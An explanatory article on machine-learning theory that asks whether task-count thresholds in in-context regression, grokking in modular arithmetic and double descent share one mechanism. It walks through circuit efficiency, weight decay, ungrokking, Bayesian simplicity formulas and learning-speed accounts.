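# Task-count thresholds, grokking and double descent: one mechanism or several

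## Generalizing after enough tasks, and after enough examples or training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match the correct answers for a set of training data. A network generalizes if it also gives correct answers for data outside that set. It can match its training data perfectly and still fail on all other data, and in some settings it goes from failing to succeeding rather suddenly.

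Some networks solve new tasks only after training on enough different tasks, and the number they need is the task-count threshold, $M^*$. Other networks, trained on a single task, fit all of its training examples early but solve new examples only much later, a delay called grokking. In double descent, the error on new data falls, rises, then falls again as the model, the dataset or the training time grows.

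These patterns look alike on a graph, and one explanation might cover them all. It holds that training favors simple solutions, and that a simple general rule eventually replaces a growing stock of memorized cases. Researchers dispute whether this mechanism operates in each of them. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that the gap between fitting the data and generalizing can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar.

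### Loss, memorization and weight decay

The loss measures how wrong a network's outputs are. When the output is a quantity, the usual loss is the squared difference between the output and the correct value, averaged over examples. When the output is a choice among labels, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. Training loss is the loss on the data used to adjust the weights. Test loss, which some papers call validation loss, is the loss on data not used in training. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a coarser measure, since two networks with 100% training accuracy can differ in training loss.

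A task here is one rule for the network to learn, such as modular addition or a linear function with particular coefficients. $M$ is the number of different tasks in training, $n$ is the number of training examples per task, and $t$ is the number of training steps.

Many different settings of a network's weights usually fit the same training data. A memorizing solution stores the particular examples or tasks from training and fails on others, while a general solution also works on new ones. One network can contain both. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes them as separate internal mechanisms, or circuits, that both perform well on the training data and whose relative strength changes during training. The critical dataset size, $n_{crit}$, is the number of examples at which the two are equally favored.

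Weight decay is a penalty on large weights. In the form that Varma and colleagues use, training minimizes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, add the same term to the loss in a simplified mathematical model of learning from many tasks. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the penalty tips the balance toward the one with smaller weights. Weight decay is therefore an explicit form of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to prefer solutions that are cheaper to represent. Training may also have such a bias when $\lambda$ is zero, for example through the starting values of the weights or the way the training steps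 move them.

### Grokking in modular arithmetic

The standard example of grokking comes from Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who in *Grokking* trained small networks to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables, including one for division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, only the remainder after division by 97 counts, and "$a$ divided by $b$" means the number that gives $a$ when multiplied by $b$. So 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 times 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The table has 9,312 entries, one for each pair in which $b$ is not zero. The network was trained on half of them and tested on the other half.

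Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the training equations. The network was a transformer, the type of architecture behind current language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half stayed barely above chance until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. For most of the run, the model therefore appeared to have overfit, since it did well on its training data but poorly on the held-out data. Test loss was consistent with this at first, rising from about step 100 to about step 100,000, but then it began to fall again.

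Power and colleagues left weight decay out of this run and extended training to a million steps to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Most of their other experiments used weight decay, which was particularly effective at improving generalization.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For another table, the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25 to 30% of the entries, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. With much larger training sets, the delay shrank and the two accuracy curves ran close together. Grokking is thus typical of datasets near the smallest size that lets the network generalize within the available training time. The networks failed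 to generalize on some rules, including one cubic polynomial modulo 97, which they only memorized even with 95% of the table as training data.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) identified the procedure a network had learned once it generalized. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs (roughly 3,800). The network fitted these quickly but took around 10,000 passes through the training set to generalize. The trained network converts each number into an angle on a circle, combines the two angles using the trigonometric formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the total. It does this at five frequencies in parallel. Deleting those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others improved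 it slightly. Unlike a stored list of sums, this procedure works for every pair of numbers, including those absent from training.

In their set-up, grokking did not occur without regularization, meaning weight decay or a similar constraint on the network. The run by Power and colleagues shows that regularization is not always necessary. The more recent *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* also shows this, by deriving how long the delay lasts without weight decay in a simple statistical model.

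Power and colleagues named grokking, although according to *To Grok Grokking* (2026), Blanc and colleagues had already noted the behavior. People have since used the term more broadly, but the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves it for a large delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, rather than every late improvement in a validation curve. The textbook also recommends reporting continuous quantities such as the loss and the size of the weights, because a measure with a cutoff can make gradual progress look like a jump.

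Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as model size, the number of examples or training time grows. The peak tends to sit near the interpolation threshold, where a model can only just fit its training data exactly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the pattern in the case of model size in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), and Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended it to training time and the number of examples in *Deep Double Descent* (2019).

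### Regression with a fixed stock of tasks

In grokking experiments of this kind the rule never changes, whereas the task-count threshold arises in a setting where the rule changes from one input to the next. The network has to infer the current rule from examples in the input and apply it, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Language models do it when a prompt contains a few worked examples of an unfamiliar format and the model continues in the same format.

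Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the effect of the number of tasks in a setting simple enough for exact comparison. Each task is a vector $w$ of 8 numbers, and each input $x$ is a vector of the same length. The target $y$ is the sum of the products of the matching entries of $w$ and $x$, plus random noise with variance 0.25. Before training, the researchers drew $M$ task vectors from a normal (bell-curve) distribution and kept them fixed throughout.

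At every training step they built new sequences, each by picking one of the $M$ vectors at random, drawing 16 fresh inputs (the context length $C$) and computing their noisy targets. A transformer then had to predict each target from its input and the complete pairs earlier in the sequence. The base model had 8 layers, and its standard run lasted 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in all. No sequence came up twice, so memorizing sequences would not have helped, and the only useful thing for the network to memorize was the list of $M$ vectors.

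After training, the researchers measured the error on new sequences from the $M$ training vectors and on sequences from new vectors drawn from the same normal distribution. The best possible predictor for each test has an exact formula, which gave them two baselines.

The predictor that is best on the training tasks computes a weighted average of the stored vectors. Its estimate of the current task after $k-1$ examples is

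$$\hat{w}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}\big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where $w^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th stored vector, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and the weights $p_i$ add up to 1. Before any example has appeared, all stored vectors count equally. Each example then reduces the weight of the vectors that predicted it badly, and after several examples most of the weight usually rests on one vector or a few. If the true vector is on the list, this is very efficient, since the examples only need to pick out one item among $M$. If the true vector is not on the list, the estimate settles near whichever stored vectors happen to fit best, and no number of examples can move it outside the region that the stored vectors span.

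The predictor that is best on new tasks is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that makes no use of the list:

$$\hat{w}_k = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ contains the earlier inputs as rows, $y$ contains their targets and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits a task vector to the examples while pulling it slightly toward zero to allow for noise. This pull is separate from weight decay, which acts on the network's weights. Because ridge regression estimates all 8 numbers from noisy data, it does somewhat worse than the averaging predictor when the task is on the list, but it works equally well for any vector from the normal distribution.

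*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two predictors by their starting assumptions about the current task. The memorizing predictor assumes that it is one of the $M$ training tasks, while the generalizing predictor assumes that it comes from the full distribution from which those $M$ were drawn.

For any finite $M$, the averaging predictor has the lowest training loss that any network could reach, so a network that fully minimized its training loss would fail on new tasks. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) remarks that, given this training objective, it would seem hopeless to expect the right answer on an unseen task.

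With up to about $2^6$ (64) training tasks, the base model matched the averaging predictor on those tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its error moved away from that of the averaging predictor and toward that of ridge regression, on both training and new tasks. Raventós and colleagues place the task-count threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 to 32,768). They located it by training on more sequences per task, which brought the network's predictions closer to ridge regression above this range and moved them further away below it. The threshold therefore marks where the effect of this extra training reverses, and performance on new tasks had already begun to improve with far fewer tasks.

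At the threshold, the network was nearly as good as ridge regression on new tasks. This was not because the 32,768 vectors cover the space so densely that every new task has a close neighbor on the list. With such dense coverage, the averaging predictor would also have done well on new tasks, but it was still much worse than ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also considered a blurred memory, in which the network stores the $M$ vectors imprecisely. They replaced each stored vector with a small cloud of nearby vectors and chose the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks. From $2^{13}$ tasks onward, the network outperformed even this version.

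Another test used task vectors midway between two training vectors. With $2^5$ training tasks, the network did no better than the averaging predictor. With $2^{10}$ it did better than the averaging predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with $2^{15}$ it matched ridge regression.

The exact threshold is specific to this set-up. With a larger network, it rose from roughly $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ and then $2^{16}$ as the dimension increased from 8 to 16 and then 32. This growth is modest compared with that of the space of possible tasks, which expands exponentially with dimension. Drawing the task vectors from a Laplace distribution instead left the threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$.

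The effect of task count also appears outside regression. As $M$ grew, Wurgaft and colleagues found the same shift from memorizing to generalizing behavior in a regression experiment, in estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a sequence of draws, and in a classification task.

### What is new at test time, and which solution fits better

"Generalization" means different things in these experiments. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), which studies grokking and in-context learning together, divides both tasks and inputs into seen and unseen groups. A network can then face an unseen input on a seen task, a seen input on an unseen task, or an unseen input on an unseen task. The modular division experiment tests unseen inputs on the one task used in training. The regression experiment tests unseen tasks, and its inputs are always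 new, even during training.

The experiments also differ in how well the memorizing solution fits the training data, which matters for any explanation based on simplicity. In grokking, both solutions can answer every training example correctly, so even a slight preference for the simpler one could decide between them. In the regression experiment, the averaging predictor has a lower training loss than ridge regression, and a preference for simplicity would have to outweigh that difference. The difference shrinks as $M$ grows, because the averaging predictor approaches ridge regression. It is clear at small $M$ in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), where each task is a random process with its own transition probabilities. Networks trained on few tasks reached a lower training loss than the general predictor but did poorly on new tasks.

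In double descent, as in grokking, training error cannot explain the improvement on new data. Belkin and colleagues point out that every model beyond the interpolation threshold fits the training data perfectly, yet the larger ones generalize better.

| | Task-count threshold | Grokking | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Number of training tasks, $M$ | Training steps, $t$; the length of the delay also depends on the number of examples, $n$ | Model size, training time or number of examples |
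| What stays fixed | The family of tasks, the network, the context length $C$ and the total number of training sequences | The single task, the network and the training set | Whichever of the three quantities are not varying, and the source of the data |
| What is new at test time | The task itself, such as a new regression vector | Inputs missing from the training set, under the same rule | Further examples from the same source |
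| Fit of the memorizing solution to the training data | Better than the general solution at any finite $M$, by a margin that shrinks as $M$ grows | Equally good in accuracy; weight decay, where present, can separate the two | Equally good beyond the interpolation threshold, where all models fit the data exactly |

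## One explanation for both: memorizing gets more expensive

Grokking and the task-count threshold would share an explanation if both depended on how complex each kind of solution is. A memorizing solution becomes more complex as it stores more cases, whether those are examples of a single task or entire tasks, while the complexity of a general solution stays the same. Past some number of cases the general solution is simpler, and if training favors simple solutions, the network ends up with it. On this view, the critical dataset size $n_{crit}$ and the task-count threshold $M^*$ both mark the number of cases beyond which the general solution is simpler.

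Varma and colleagues worked out the argument for examples, measuring complexity by the size of a network's weights, while Wurgaft and colleagues worked it out for tasks, using the length of a computer program.

### How weight decay selects between circuits

A network that chooses among labels gives each one a score, called a logit, and the cross-entropy loss converts the scores into probabilities. Even when the network already gives the right label the highest score on every training example, it can lower its loss by multiplying all its scores by the same number above 1, because this moves the probability of the right label closer to 100%. Larger scores generally take larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training settles where raising the scores further would increase the weight penalty by more than it lowers the cross-entropy loss.

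A network can contain several circuits that each answer the training examples correctly, and it adds up the scores they give each possible answer. Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm, the overall size of its weights. Strengthening a more efficient circuit while weakening a less efficient one can therefore reduce the penalty on weight norm without changing the training scores. This is why training can keep changing the network long after training accuracy reaches 100%.

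This explanation of grokking has three conditions: the network can form both a memorizing circuit and a general one, the general circuit is more efficient, and the general circuit takes longer to learn. The memorizing circuit therefore develops first and produces the early perfect training accuracy. As the general circuit grows, weight decay shifts weight toward it, and test accuracy rises late.

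They used a small simulation to check that these conditions are enough. Two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits, each with an adjustable strength. Both tables gave the right label on training examples, but on test examples the memorizing table confidently gave wrong ones. At equal strength, the memorizing table used two units of weight norm and the general table one. The starting values made the general table slow to gain strength. Test loss fell late, after the general table began to grow noticeably stronger around step 2,500. When the researchers made the general table use four units, test loss never fell. When they let both tables learn at the same speed, test loss stayed close to training loss, with no delay. Since the simulation starts with a ready-made general solution, it tests the logic of the explanation but doesn't show whether real networks meet the conditions.

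The simulation also has an exact solution for how training should divide strength between circuits. Let $w_i$ be the strength of circuit $i$ and $P_i$ its weight norm at strength 1. Multiplying all the weights of a simple network by a constant $c$ multiplies its output by $c^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ corresponds to the number of layers. A circuit at strength $w_i$ therefore has a weight norm of $w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i$, and the total penalty is

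$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \left(w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i\right)^2$$

If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit receives all the strength. If $\kappa$ is below 2, every circuit keeps some, in the proportion

$$w_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

The simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$, which makes the exponent $-3$, so a circuit with half the cost ends up eight times as strong. Circuits with equal costs end up equally strong. The weight decay strength $\lambda$ does not appear in this proportion, so the theory implies that $n_{crit}$ does not depend on $\lambda$, as long as there is some weight decay. Varma and colleagues tested that implication separately.

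### Measuring the cost of each solution

Varma and colleagues argue that the general circuit should be the efficient one by considering what happens when the training set grows by one example. If the network already answers the new example correctly, its loss hardly changes and its weights can stay as they are. If it answers wrongly, it has to change, and the change should usually require larger weights, because if a network with smaller weights could fit all the examples, including the new one, training would have arrived at it on the smaller dataset too.

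A general solution answers every new example correctly, so the resources it needs should not depend on the number of training examples, $n$. A memorizing solution fails on nearly every new example, so it should need more resources as $n$ grows. With fewer than about five examples, memorizing must need very few resources, and the two solutions should need equal resources at some larger $n$, called $n_{crit}$, if there are enough possible inputs. In a small enough table, memorizing could still need fewer resources even when the training set contains every entry.

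Varma and colleagues then measured how much weight norm memorizing and generalizing each require in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorize, they gave the training examples random labels. Random labels follow no rule, so they attributed the whole weight norm to memorizing. To get networks that only generalize, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the scores came from the trigonometric procedure that Nanda and colleagues had identified.

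They repeated both kinds of training with different dataset sizes, weight decay strengths and random starting values, and recorded each network's score for the correct label, weight norm and $n$. They then sorted the networks into six bands by score and compared weight norms within each band across values of $n$. As $n$ increased, memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same score, while the weight norm of general networks stayed flat.

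The measurements vary widely with the random starting values. They vary much more among the memorizing networks, and the most efficient of these are more efficient than some general networks. Varma and colleagues suspect that many circuits can carry out the same procedure with different efficiency, and that the starting values determine which one training finds. For example, a network can do modular addition with different sets of frequencies, and some sets may be more efficient than others.

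Random labels may also overstate how much a network must store to memorize real sums. In a table of sums, $a + b$ and $b + a$ have the same answer, and Varma and colleagues note that networks can use this symmetry when they memorize. They could not do so if the label for each entry were drawn at random. The amount to store should still rise with $n$, because each new pair of numbers adds to it, but the crossing point for real sums could lie at a larger $n$ than an estimate based on random-label networks.

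Another experiment used networks containing both circuits. As $n$ increased, the ratio of the trigonometric procedure's score to the score from everything else rose steadily, by six orders of magnitude in total. The method for separating the two scores is imperfect, and Varma and colleagues expect it to count some of the memorizing circuit's output as the general circuit's. This error could inflate the ratio, but it is less likely to produce such a large, steady trend.

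### Taking examples away from a network that has grokked

If networks favor the more efficient solution, a network should give up a general solution when its training set becomes so small that memorizing is more efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they named ungrokking, before they looked for it. They trained a network on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 until it generalized perfectly, then continued training it on a small subset of the same sums.

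The second stage added no new examples, and the general solution still answered all the remaining ones correctly. Yet when the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Final test accuracy changed sharply around a certain subset size. In a larger set of runs, with seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 and ten starting points for each, some networks at intermediate sizes settled at middling accuracy. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations, and test accuracy often fell close to zero.

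Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for this explanation. A network that memorizes from the beginning may have failed to find the general solution, but a network that ungroks had already found it, and further training replaced it. Ungrokking also differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning new material, because the researchers only removed examples.

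The second prediction concerned datasets close to $n_{crit}$, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. In this range, the theory allows training either to give all the strength to one circuit or to leave a mixture of the two. A mixture would produce a late rise in test accuracy that stops partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

It is hard to observe in practice. The time a network takes to grok grows faster than exponentially as $n$ shrinks, and $n_{crit}$ is well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. $n_{crit}$ also varies from run to run with the network's random starting values. The researchers trained 200 networks on modular addition, with 10 starting points for each of 20 dataset sizes spaced evenly from 1,500 to 2,050 examples (roughly 12 to 16% of the table). They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of $n_{crit}$ in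 the hope that chance would balance the two circuits in some runs.

At least 6 of the 200 networks showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, and one example reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the training set before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million passes and stayed there for another 10 million. It then rose to 100% as the weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues speculate that training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit.

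Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does. It appeared in only six of 200 runs, the theory also allowed the opposite result, and Varma and colleagues guess that longer training would have turned many of the semi-grokking runs into full grokking.

The two experiments also give different crossing points. Networks that started from random values reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If $n_{crit}$ depended only on the efficiency of two fixed solutions, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of $n_{crit}$ is oversimplified, because the course of training affects which circuits a network finds and how efficient they are.

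### The same argument with tasks in place of examples

When tasks take the place of examples, the memorizing solution fits the training data better, so a preference for simplicity has to outweigh that advantage. Wurgaft and colleagues show how it can by modeling training as a competition between two hypotheses, where evidence from the data gradually corrects an initial preference for the simpler one.

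They tested the idea in three settings:

- **Urns.** Each task is an urn holding several types of ball in fixed proportions. The network sees a sequence of draws and predicts the next one. The memorizing predictor weighs up the training urns according to how well they match the draws so far. The generalizing predictor counts how often each type has appeared and adds one to every count.
- **Regression.** The set-up follows that of Raventós and colleagues, and the two predictors are again the weighted average of stored vectors and ridge regression.
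- **Classification.** Each task is an item, represented by a random vector, together with a label of 0 or 1. The network sees a series of slightly distorted items with their labels, followed by a distorted copy of one of them without its label. The memorizing predictor ignores the series and recalls the label of the stored item that the query most resembles. The generalizing predictor finds the matching item in the series and copies its label.

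For each configuration they trained 11 small transformers, with $M$ ranging from 4 to 4,096, and saved copies of the networks during training. The networks shifted to generalizing behavior as $M$ grew. At intermediate values of $M$, they also shifted during training, starting closer to the generalizing predictor and later moving toward the memorizing one.

Their formula gives the log-odds of the memorizing predictor after $t$ training steps with $M$ tasks:

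$$\eta(t, M) = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(M) - \Delta K(M)^{\beta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the log odds of the memorizing predictor over the generalizing one, so a positive $\eta$ means the memorizing predictor is more probable. The first term represents the evidence from the training data, and the second represents the preference for simplicity.

$\Delta L(M)$ is the average loss of the generalizing predictor on the training tasks minus that of the memorizing predictor. It measures how much better memorizing fits the data, and it shrinks as $M$ grows.

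The factor $t^{1-\alpha}$ determines how fast the evidence accumulates. An ideal learner would use every sample fully, so its evidence would grow in proportion to $t$. In a neural network, the loss typically falls as a power of training time, so each step lowers it less than the one before. Wurgaft and colleagues added up these improvements over a run and obtained an effective number of samples proportional to $t^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a network would need four times as many steps to gather twice as much evidence. The constant $\gamma$ converts this number into units of evidence.

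The complexity term is the difference between the costs of the two predictors:

$$\Delta K(M)^{\beta} = \log 2 \cdot \left(K_{mem}^{\beta} - K_{gen}^{\beta}\right)$$

$K$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that implements the predictor. No method can compute this length exactly, so the researchers estimated an upper limit. They compressed each predictor's Python code and any data it needs with four standard compression programs and kept the smallest result. The exponent $\beta$ allows for the possibility that a predictor with a short Python program is not equally simple for a transformer to implement.

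The memorizing program gets longer as $M$ grows because it has to include the list of training tasks. At 32 bits per number, a list of 4,096 vectors with eight numbers each takes up about a million bits before compression. Ridge regression takes a few lines of code for any number of tasks.

The log-odds then determine the prediction of the network as a whole. The probability of the memorizing predictor is

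$$p_{mem} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}$$

and the formula predicts that the network's output will be a blend, with a share $p_{mem}$ from the memorizing predictor and the rest from the generalizing one. At $\eta = 0$ each contributes half, and at $\eta = 3$ the memorizing predictor contributes about 95%.

An invented example shows how this produces a task-count threshold. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and, for some $M$, the product $\gamma\,\Delta L$ is 0.5 and the complexity term is 50. The two terms are equal when $\sqrt{t}$ is 100, after 10,000 steps. If a larger $M$ halves the loss difference and doubles the complexity term, the two terms are equal only when $\sqrt{t}$ is 400, after 160,000 steps. After 100,000 steps of training, the network with the smaller $M$ is therefore memorizing, while the one with the larger $M$ is still generalizing. For a run of fixed length, $M^*$ is the value of $M$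 at which $\eta$ reaches zero exactly at the end of training, so a longer run should have a higher threshold.

### How closely the formula matches trained networks

For each combination of network width, context length $C$ and task dimension, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. They fitted these to the outputs of the trained transformers and did not use the transformers' weights. They used 80% of the combinations of $t$ and $M$ for fitting and the other 20% for testing.

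In regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on average. In classification, its mean agreement with them was 0.92, and in the urn setting the mean rank correlation was 0.97. The researchers also compared the predicted $p_{mem}$ with a direct measurement, not used in the fitting, of whether each transformer's output was closer to the memorizing or the generalizing predictor. The correlations were 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings. Removing any of the three fitted numbers made the match worse. Without $\beta$ the penalty on complexity was much too severe, and without $\alpha$ the shift to memorizing came much too early.

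An earlier method, which also describes a network as a blend of known predictors, fits the shares separately for every combination of $t$ and $M$. Applied to many of these experiments, it would need more than 900 fitted numbers. The formula does the same with three, which is a considerable achievement. Still, the correlations probably make the test look harder than it was, because over most of the range the networks were clearly close to one predictor or the other. The formula only had to locate the boundary between the two regions and describe how gradual it is.

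The formula also does not apply early in training. Wurgaft and colleagues exclude the period before the network's output comes close to some blend of the two predictors, because the formula would otherwise imply that an untrained network generalizes perfectly. They chose the cutoff by judgment.

The complexity estimate also failed in three classification conditions with 16-dimensional items. The networks memorized when there were few tasks, although the compressed programs for the two predictors were about the same length. To get a good fit in these conditions, the researchers multiplied the length of the generalizing program by 5. Networks trained with a constant learning rate (the size of each training step) also often stopped moving toward the memorizing predictor before they reached it, whereas the formula predicts that they reach it if it has the lower loss. The analysis covers only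 sequences from the training tasks, and the researchers leave its extension to new tasks for later work.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reached a similar formula from different assumptions. They trained two-layer transformers on the regression problem, with $M$ from 1 to $2^{15}$ and with unlimited tasks. The networks ended up close to the memorizing predictor with 128 tasks or fewer and close to ridge regression with 362 or more. These counts are far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found with an 8-layer network, although the two groups also used different noise levels and located the threshold differently.

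Their explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same result. With $s$ training samples, the log-odds in favor of memorizing are approximately

$$s\,(L_{gen} - L_{mem}) - (c_{mem} - c_{gen})\log s$$

where $L$ is the training loss of each solution and $c$ measures its complexity. This complexity, the local learning coefficient, reflects how quickly the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from the solution. A solution has a low coefficient if many neighboring settings work almost as well. The loss term grows in proportion to $s$ and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so a more accurate but more complex solution eventually wins.

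The theory describes a statistical procedure that updates probabilities over all possible weights, which is not how networks train. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the formula only for qualitative predictions, with training time in place of $s$. As they expected, the estimated complexity of their networks that memorized rose with $M$ and passed that of the ridge solution. Above 32 tasks, however, it unexpectedly leveled off, which they take as a sign that these networks may not have fully reached the memorizing predictor.

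### Matching the two accounts

The argument that memorizing takes more resources as examples are added closely matches the argument for tasks in most respects, but the two differ in how well the memorizing solution fits the data and in which solution the model learns first.

| | Examples of one task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Main account | Varma and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues |
| Number that raises the cost of memorizing | $n$ | $M$ |
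| Memorizing solution | A circuit that stores individual answers | A predictor that stores the training tasks |
| General solution | The trigonometric procedure for modular addition | Ridge regression, or its counterpart in the other settings |
| Measure of cost | Weight norm needed for a given score | Length of the compressed program, adjusted by $\beta$ |
| Source of the preference for low cost | Weight decay | An assumed initial preference for short programs |
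| Crossing point | $n_{crit}$ | $M^*$, for a given $t$ |
| Training loss | Equal, or nearly so | Lower for memorizing, by a margin that shrinks as $M$ grows |
| Order during training | Memorizing, then general | General, then memorizing if training lasts long enough |

The parallel also holds near the crossing point. Semi-grokking networks combine the two circuits, and the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues predicts a blend of the two predictors when $\eta$ is close to zero. Consistent with this, the networks that Carroll and colleagues trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended up between the two predictors.

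Varma and colleagues proposed extending their explanation to in-context learning, a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its input. Singh and colleagues had found that this ability faded during long training without weight decay but remained strong with it. Varma and colleagues suggested that the ability comes from a general solution, which weight decay favors once the dataset is large enough. This would explain why weight decay preserves the ability, but not why the ability fades without it. The loss term in the other account could explain the fading, because the memorizing solution fits the training data better.

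If $M^*$ and $n_{crit}$ are the same kind of crossing point, a network that has learned to solve new regression tasks should lose that ability when it continues training on a small subset of its original tasks. This should happen even though ridge regression would still predict those tasks fairly well.

### Equal training loss and the missing delay

The harder test is whether the formula for tasks can reproduce grokking when examples take the place of tasks. If the two solutions in modular addition have equal training losses, $\Delta L$ is zero and the first term of the formula disappears, which leaves

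$$\eta = -\Delta K(n)^{\beta}$$

This expression does not contain $t$. When $n$ is above the crossing point, the memorizing program is longer. A table of answers to the roughly 3,800 sums in the experiment of Nanda and colleagues takes about 26,000 bits, while a program for modular addition needs only a line or so of code. The log-odds are therefore negative from the first step and stay the same throughout training. The formula predicts that the network generalizes immediately, but real networks memorize first and generalize only after thousands more passes through the data.

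In practice $\Delta L$ could differ slightly from zero, but this would only strengthen the prediction of immediate generalization, because at the same weight norm the more efficient general circuit gives higher scores to the right labels and has the lower loss. For the formula to predict memorizing early and the general solution later, memorizing would have to be simpler, which contradicts the assumption that explains the threshold.

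Carroll and colleagues' formula has the same difficulty. When two solutions have equal loss, its complexity term increasingly favors the simpler one as training proceeds. They acknowledge that the trade-off between loss and complexity does not account for transitions in which complexity falls, such as grokking, but say the wider theory can describe them through smaller terms that their formula leaves out. These terms, which include the effect of the initial probabilities over weights, matter most when there are few samples.

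A defender of the unified view can reply that the theory of circuit efficiency already contains what is missing. Its third condition is that the general circuit takes longer to learn. In the simulation, this condition caused the delay, which vanished when both tables learned at the same speed. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues needs a similar addition, because it describes a choice between two predictors that the network can already carry out and omits the period in which the network learns them. In a combined account, each solution could emerge at its own speed, and cost could determine which one the network keeps.

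This reply is reasonable, and it limits what cost can explain. The rising cost of memorizing can explain why the thresholds exist and why ungrokking happens. But the timing of grokking depends on learning speed, and the cost argument doesn't imply that a low-cost solution is slow to learn. Varma and colleagues support the slow-learning condition with the finding by Nanda and colleagues that the general circuit develops and strengthens long after training accuracy is perfect. They list as open questions why it develops slowly and why the time to grok rises steeply as $n$ falls.

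The added condition also has to work differently in the two settings. In regression with an intermediate number of tasks, the general solution comes first, and Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity. In modular addition the general solution is also the simpler one, but it comes second. The two accounts are consistent because their preferences for simplicity act in different ways. Weight decay favors circuits that need smaller weights, but only among circuits that are already present, so it has little influence over which one develops first. The preference in the Bayesian formula applies before there is any evidence from the data. A single account of both transitions would have to explain why simplicity gives a solution an early advantage in one setting but not in the other.

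## A second explanation: a race between learning speeds

The first explanation, based on how efficiently a network can represent each solution, accounts for grokking only if the general solution also takes longer to learn. A second explanation makes learning speed the main cause. A network can develop a memorizing solution and a general one at the same time but at different speeds. Once one of them has removed most of the training loss, little loss remains to drive learning of the other. On this view, the solution the network learns first determines how it behaves on new data, regardless of which one it can represent more efficiently.

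*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) gives the most detailed version of this explanation for task-count thresholds. It derives a threshold from two learning times and checks it against trained transformers. For grokking, several theories attribute the delay in generalization to a part of the network that learns slowly.

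### Memorizing labels or copying them

Nguyen and Reddy used a classification problem much like the one Wurgaft and colleagues studied, in which a network can either recall an item's stored label or copy the label of a matching item in the sequence. Before training, they drew $M$ items, each a random vector of 63 numbers, and gave each one a random label of +1 or −1. Each training sequence contained $C$ of these items with their labels, followed by one of those $C$ items again, without its label. Each item-label pair counts as one task, and a network that only stores pairs fails on new ones.

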